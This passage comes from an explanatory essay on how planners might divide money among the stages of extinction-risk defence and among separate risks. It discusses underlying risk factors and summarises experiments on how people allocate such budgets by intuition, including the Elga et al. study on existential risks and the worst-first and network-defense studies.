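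The model is less suited to extinction because it measures losses in consumption, which Martin and Pindyck list as a problem in *Death and Destruction* (2017). They added deaths in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2019) and found that avoiding major pandemics would be worth 10% or more of annual consumption. They also found that the risk of pandemics made people willing to pay more to reduce the risk of economic losses.

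With extinction, a second threat has the opposite effect. If two independent threats each have a 50% chance of killing everyone, removing one raises the chance of survival from 25% to 50%. If it were the only threat, removing it would raise the chance of survival from 50% to 100%, twice the gain. The effect almost disappears when both threats are small. At 1% each, removing one adds 0.99 percentage points with the other present and one point without it. A planner can therefore add up the probabilities of small extinction risks, as we did for A and B.

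### How many stages are there?

An equal split is less neutral than it sounds, because it depends on how the planner draws the stages, even when the danger and the available defences are the same. With three stages and $60 million, each stage gets $20 million. If another planner divides response into two stages, keeping an outbreak within one city and keeping it within one country, each of the four stages gets $15 million, so response as a whole gets $30 million. If a third planner keeps response whole but counts seven laboratory safeguards as seven stages of prevention, prevention gets almost $47 million.

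The number of stages shouldn't matter, as with Cotton-Barratt's laboratory safeguards. The rule is still usable if the planner compares what the next dollar would achieve at each stage instead of giving every stage an equal share.

Under the power law, the best division of $60 million was $30 million for prevention (α = 0.3), $20 million for response (α = 0.2) and $10 million for resilience (α = 0.1). Suppose the 0.2 for response consists of 0.12 for work within the city and 0.08 for work at the border. Dividing the money in proportion to α then gives those two stages $12 million and $8 million. Response still gets $20 million, and the shares for prevention and resilience don't change.

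The new stages do have to be real ones. A useful test is whether the defence could stop the catastrophe even if all the others had failed. Border controls pass, because they could stop an outbreak that had already escaped from the city. Detection and response fail, because neither can contain an outbreak without the other. If a planner treated them as two stages, with failure rates of 90% and 50%, multiplying these would give a g of 45%, whereas the correct figure in the earlier example was 95%.

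### Work on what weakens every defence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open how to divide money between risks, and they acknowledge that they haven't considered interactions between stages or between risks. They also write that dividing resources between the stages is "not necessarily the most central task of extinction risk management". It may be better to work on *underlying risk factors*, which weaken the defences against many risks but may not be able to cause extinction themselves.

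Bad global governance is their main example. A regional war that never spreads could still damage the cooperation countries need to contain a pandemic. As economies gradually become more specialised and interdependent, survivors of a global catastrophe may also find it harder to manage without the rest of the system. In the interview, Cotton-Barratt asked listeners to imagine fighting a pandemic without international communication, or without anyone whose job was to plan for one.

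The paper uses the Tenerife disaster, the deadliest accident in aviation history, to illustrate how one event can disable the defence against another. A terrorist attack at a different airport forced planes to divert to Tenerife. The airport there became so congested that planes could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and takeoff, and two collided on the runway. Anyone who studied only runway safety, or only terrorism, would probably have missed the connection.

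We can compare this kind of work with work on a single stage by adding up its effects on every stage of every risk. Suppose ten risks contribute equally to the total chance of extinction. Halving one factor for one of them lowers the total by 5%. A reform of global governance that lowered c, g and e by 2% each for all ten risks would lower the total by 5.9%.

The reform could also have side effects. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that closer global coordination can increase interdependence, which may raise the risk of system-wide failures if people manage it badly. If the reform lowered c and g by 2% but raised e by 4%, almost all of the benefit would disappear.

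Neglectedness is another reason for small donors to hesitate. Suppose governments already spend $50 billion on diplomacy and international institutions that help at all three stages, and that α for this spending is 0.3 at each stage. Another $10 million adds 0.02% to that spending and lowers the total risk by about 0.018%. If the donor instead doubles a $10 million budget at a neglected stage of one of the ten risks, with the same α, the total risk falls by about 1.9%, roughly a hundred times as much.

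These budgets are invented, and a dollar spent on a well-chosen reform might achieve far more than the average dollar spent on diplomacy. The donor could look for a neglected part of global governance, such as an agreement on sharing early warnings of outbreaks, and estimate its effect directly. A government has less reason to avoid the broader work, because it can change its own policies as well as spend money. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether the next dollar does more good against a specific risk, a group of similar risks or an underlying risk factor.

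## Do people divide such budgets well by intuition?

Most people who divide a budget will choose a split that seems sensible, without calculating marginal returns or writing out a separate product for each risk. Psychologists and economists have tested how well people do this, though mostly on problems that differ from dividing money among stages.

*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) reports the experiment closest in subject. Participants imagined running an organisation that works to prevent human extinction. They divided a hypothetical $100 million among three independent risks, with the goal of maximising the chance that humanity would survive all three.

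### The best split

For each risk, s is the chance of surviving it if nobody spends anything more, and a is how much that chance would rise if the whole budget went to that risk. Returns are linear, so half the budget brings half the rise. The chance of surviving all the risks is the product of the separate survival chances.

Elga and colleagues prove that the best split depends only on the ratio s/a for each risk. They call this ratio *complacency*, because a high ratio is a reason to worry less about that risk. It equals the number of whole budgets it would take to double the chance of surviving the risk.

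Suppose the first risk has s = 4% and a = 5%, and the second has s = 40% and a = 40%. Doubling the chance of survival costs $80 million for the first and $100 million for the second, so the planner should start with the first risk. After $20 million, the chance of surviving the first risk is 5%, and doubling it would cost $100 million, the same as for the second. The planner should then divide the remaining $80 million equally, which gives the first risk $60 million in total and the second $40 million.

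| Division of $100 million | Survive first risk | Survive second risk | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | 4% | 40% | 1.6% |
| All on the second | 4% | 80% | 3.2% |
| All on the first | 9% | 40% | 3.6% |
| Even split | 6.5% | 60% | 3.9% |
| 60/40 | 7% | 56% | 3.92% |

If the money could go to only one risk, it should go to the first, even though it would buy five percentage points there and 40 at the second. The same method works for three or more risks. Money goes to the risk with the lowest ratio until that ratio reaches the next lowest, and a risk whose ratio is too high gets nothing.

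### What participants did

The researchers wrote 120 tasks, choosing the numbers so that the best answers covered the whole range of possible splits. Each participant did six of them. In the first experiment, in November 2023, participants saw the chance of each disaster and how much the money would reduce it. The analysis included 783 people from the United States who had passed an attention check.

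On average, participants spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero when one risk gets all the money and about 1.10 when all three get equal amounts. The average was 1.03 for participants and 0.83 for the best answers. For example, a split of $50 million, $30 million and $20 million has an entropy of 1.03, and a split of $68 million, $22 million and $10 million has one of 0.83.

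Some of this difference may come from averaging. The researchers describe a bias in participants' mean allocations, and if half of a group gives everything to one risk and half gives everything to another, the mean is an even split that nobody chose. So the figures may overstate how evenly each person divided the money.

The second mistake was to pay too little attention to low chances of survival. The researchers fitted a formula in which a risk's share of the money rises with a and falls as s rises, with a separate weight for each. Participants gave more money to the risks where it would achieve more, and their weight on a was 2.39, fairly close to the 2.98 for the best answers. But they hardly favored the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Their weight on s was 0.97, compared with 3.63 for the best answers.

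One explanation is that people found the ratio hard to work out, so in January 2024 the researchers gave new participants two clearer versions of the same tasks. One version, with 797 people in the analysis, gave the chance of avoiding each disaster before and after spending the whole budget. The other, with 492, also gave the factor by which the whole budget would multiply that chance. In the example above, the factors would be 2.25 for the first risk and 2 for the second, so participants could see which risk to put first without calculating.

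Neither version helped. Allocations were highly correlated with those in the first experiment (0.83 and 0.90), and the weight on s fell further, to 0.34 and 0.40. The correlation with the best answers was 0.52 in both versions, down from 0.74. The multiplying factors also seem to have confused people, since 59% of those who saw them failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other groups. (The researchers also report that average allocations did not differ between versions, but that test could not have found a difference. The three shares in every task add up to 100%, so they always average a third.)

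How much these mistakes matter depends on the task. In the worked example, an even split is almost as good as the best split. But suppose one risk has s = 2% and a = 50%, and another has s = 50% and a = 10%. Spending the whole budget on the first risk gives a 26% chance of surviving both, while an even split gives about 15%.

Elga and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were members of the public and that someone should repeat the experiment with policymakers. They also say that linear returns are unrealistic in most cases, and that they do not know why participants divided the money as they did.

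### When the risks are small

When Elga posted the results on a forum, a commenter, Vasco, objected that the risks in the paper's example were far too large. The chances of disaster were 98%, 91% and 57%, which left humanity less than a 0.08% chance of surviving all three. When every risk is small, the chance of surviving them all is close to 100% minus the sum of the risks. A planner can then ignore s and fund work on whichever risk falls most per dollar, at least until returns diminish.

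Elga agreed, and worked out how much s still matters. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, raising the first slightly is worth 10% more than raising the second by the same amount. If they are 80% and 99%, it is worth about 24% more. Most estimates of extinction risk are low enough that this difference is minor, so neglecting low survival chances would do little harm in practice.

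Spreading the money too evenly could still do harm. Suppose the chances of extinction from two risks are 1% and 2%, and the whole budget could cut the first by 0.5 percentage points or the second by 0.6. If returns are linear, the whole budget should go to the second risk. That adds 0.59 points to the chance of surviving both, compared with 0.54 for an even split.

### Separate risks and successive stages

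The three risks in the experiment are separate, and humanity has to survive all of them. The stages of a single catastrophe form a chain, so humanity survives if any one defence works. This difference reverses the best strategy when returns are linear.

Two examples show why. In the first, we face two separate risks, each with a 50% chance of survival, and spending the whole budget on either risk would raise the chance of surviving it to 90%. In the second, a single risk has two stages, each with a 50% breakthrough probability, and spending the whole budget on either stage would cut that stage's probability to 10%.

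| Chance that humanity survives | Even split | Everything on one |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate risks | 70% × 70% = 49% | 90% × 50% = 45% |
| Two stages of one risk | 1 − 30% × 30% = 91% | 1 − 10% × 50% = 95% |

When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest if they are equal. With separate risks, the planner wants to maximize the product of the chances of survival, so it is better to spread the money. With stages, the planner wants to minimize the product of the breakthrough probabilities, so it is better to concentrate the money, as we saw with the straight-line curve. Someone who always splits the money evenly would therefore divide it well between two risks but badly between two stages.

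The experiment therefore doesn't directly test the rule of thumb for stages. Participants were also told exactly what their money would achieve and nothing about earlier spending, so they didn't have to judge whether a small budget meant easy gains. The experiment does show that many people have trouble with chances that multiply, even when part of the arithmetic is done for them.

### Fixing the worst link first

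Other experiments found the opposite mistake about low chances. *The Worst-First Heuristic* (Lewis, Feiler and Adner, 2023) reports nine experiments with 3,653 participants on projects that succeed only if two independent things both go right. Suppose one has a 20% chance and the other a 40% chance. Raising the first to 35% or the second to 70% brings the chance of overall success to 14%, so the two improvements are equally good. Participants tended to prefer raising the lower chance.

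In the first experiment, people could improve their chance of winning a small bonus by typing "ab" over and over. They agreed to do this 59% of the time when it would improve the weaker link, and 49% when it would improve the stronger link by an equally valuable amount. Lewis and colleagues had expected the reverse, because the improvements to the stronger link were larger in percentage points. In the second experiment, they added one to four points to the stronger link's improvements, which made them more valuable than the weaker link's, and people were still five to nine points less likely to work for them. A sample of managers showed the same preference in a business decision described without numbers.

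Feiler says in the Tuck School of Business' *Why Managers May Forgo Small Wins* that participants are right to think a one-point gain is worth more at the weaker link, but that they "use that logic like a sledgehammer". He and his co-authors worry that policymakers may likewise neglect threats to humanity that seem less severe but would be easier to reduce.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Elga and colleagues, whose participants cared too little about the worst odds. In the 20% and 40% example, the formula fitted to those participants gives the weaker link only 38% of the money, when the best split is even. The tasks were different, since one group divided a budget among three risks, while the other accepted or refused a single improvement or chose between two. Attention may also have played a part. Lewis and colleagues excluded many people who misunderstood the task or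 rushed, and found signs that less attentive participants favored the stronger link, apparently because its improvements were larger numbers. Some of the people dividing the $100 million may have reasoned the same way.

A worst-first habit would be more harmful for stages than for separate risks. The weakest defence has the highest breakthrough probability, so, as we saw, reducing that probability by one percentage point helps least. The weakest defence could also be a stage that a risk is almost certain to pass, which is Cotton-Barratt's exception to the rule. But these experiments only tested tasks where everything had to go right, so they don't show whether people have the same habit when one success is enough.

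### An experiment with a chain

The closest thing to a test of how people divide effort across successive stages is a computer security experiment. In *Network defense and behavioral biases*, Woods, Abdallah and colleagues (2021) asked 91 students at Purdue University to protect a critical system from a computerised attacker, and analysed the choices of 87 of them. The attacker had to pass along several connections to reach the system, and a student won by stopping it at any one of them. Students divided 24 units of defence among the connections and earned money if they won a randomly chosen round.

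In several versions, the attacker could choose between two routes that shared one connection. In two of these, the best plan was to put all 24 units on the shared connection, where they would protect both routes. Only 26.4% of students did so in one version and 16.1% in the other. In the first version, the best plan stops the attack 73% of the time, while spreading the units as evenly as possible stops it about 54% of the time.

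Many students seem to have liked spreading their units for its own sake. In another version, one connection was never worth defending, but 46% of students gave it more than one unit on average. When one route had five connections and the other had two, both routes should have received equal protection, but over half of the students gave more to the longer one. We would expect this from people who give each connection a similar amount. In the same way, a planner who gives every stage an equal share will put more effort into whichever defence has been divided into the most stages.

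Economists call this habit *naive diversification*. Benartzi and Thaler described it in a 2001 study of retirement savings plans. As Woods and colleagues explain, people with n options tend to put about 1/n of their money into each. They call the habit especially naive in their own experiment, because the connections were different ways to protect the same thing rather than different investments.

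Some students also preferred to stop the attack early and others to stop it late, although the timing didn't affect their winnings and they saw the result all at once. The researchers suggest that stopping it early reduces dread, while stopping it late puts off possible bad news. People might favor prevention, or a last refuge, for similar reasons. There is a good argument for stopping real catastrophes early, though, since this also prevents the smaller disasters.

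Professionals may not do better than students. Woods and colleagues cite a review of 13 experiments, only one of which found that professionals' decisions were closer to standard economic theory than students' were. Practice seems to help a little, though people who plan for extinction risks don't get repeated attempts. Over ten rounds, students moved some of their units to the shared connection. In *BASCPS* (2020), a related experiment with 145 students, average spending on the most important connection also rose.

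The students' task still differs from dividing money among prevention, response and resilience. The attacker could see the defences and choose the weaker route, the same spending had the same effect on every connection, and none had received more money than the others earlier. No one seems to have run an experiment in which people divide a budget among the successive stages of one catastrophe when earlier spending was unequal.

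In that situation, a preference for even splits could help or harm, depending on whether people even out their own contributions or the stages' total budgets. In the earlier example, splitting the $5 million gift equally did less good than giving it all to the stage with the smallest budget. A donor who tried to even out the total budgets would have chosen the better option without any calculation. Evening out the totals also follows the rule of thumb when the stages are equally tractable.

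### Choosing between whole plans

Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each with its estimated effect on the total risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one by one. They did not test this, but the worst-first experiments give it some support. People no longer favored the weaker link when Lewis and colleagues presented the same decision as a choice between two separate lotteries. But the bias persisted when people decided whether to work for a single improvement, even when they were shown the resulting chance of overall success.

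A foundation could therefore ask its staff to write out three or four ways of spending the whole budget, with the estimated value of p for each, and then choose one plan instead of approving grants separately. This takes more information than the rule of thumb, because someone has to estimate p for every plan. A foundation that turned to the rule because it had no such estimates would have to produce them first.
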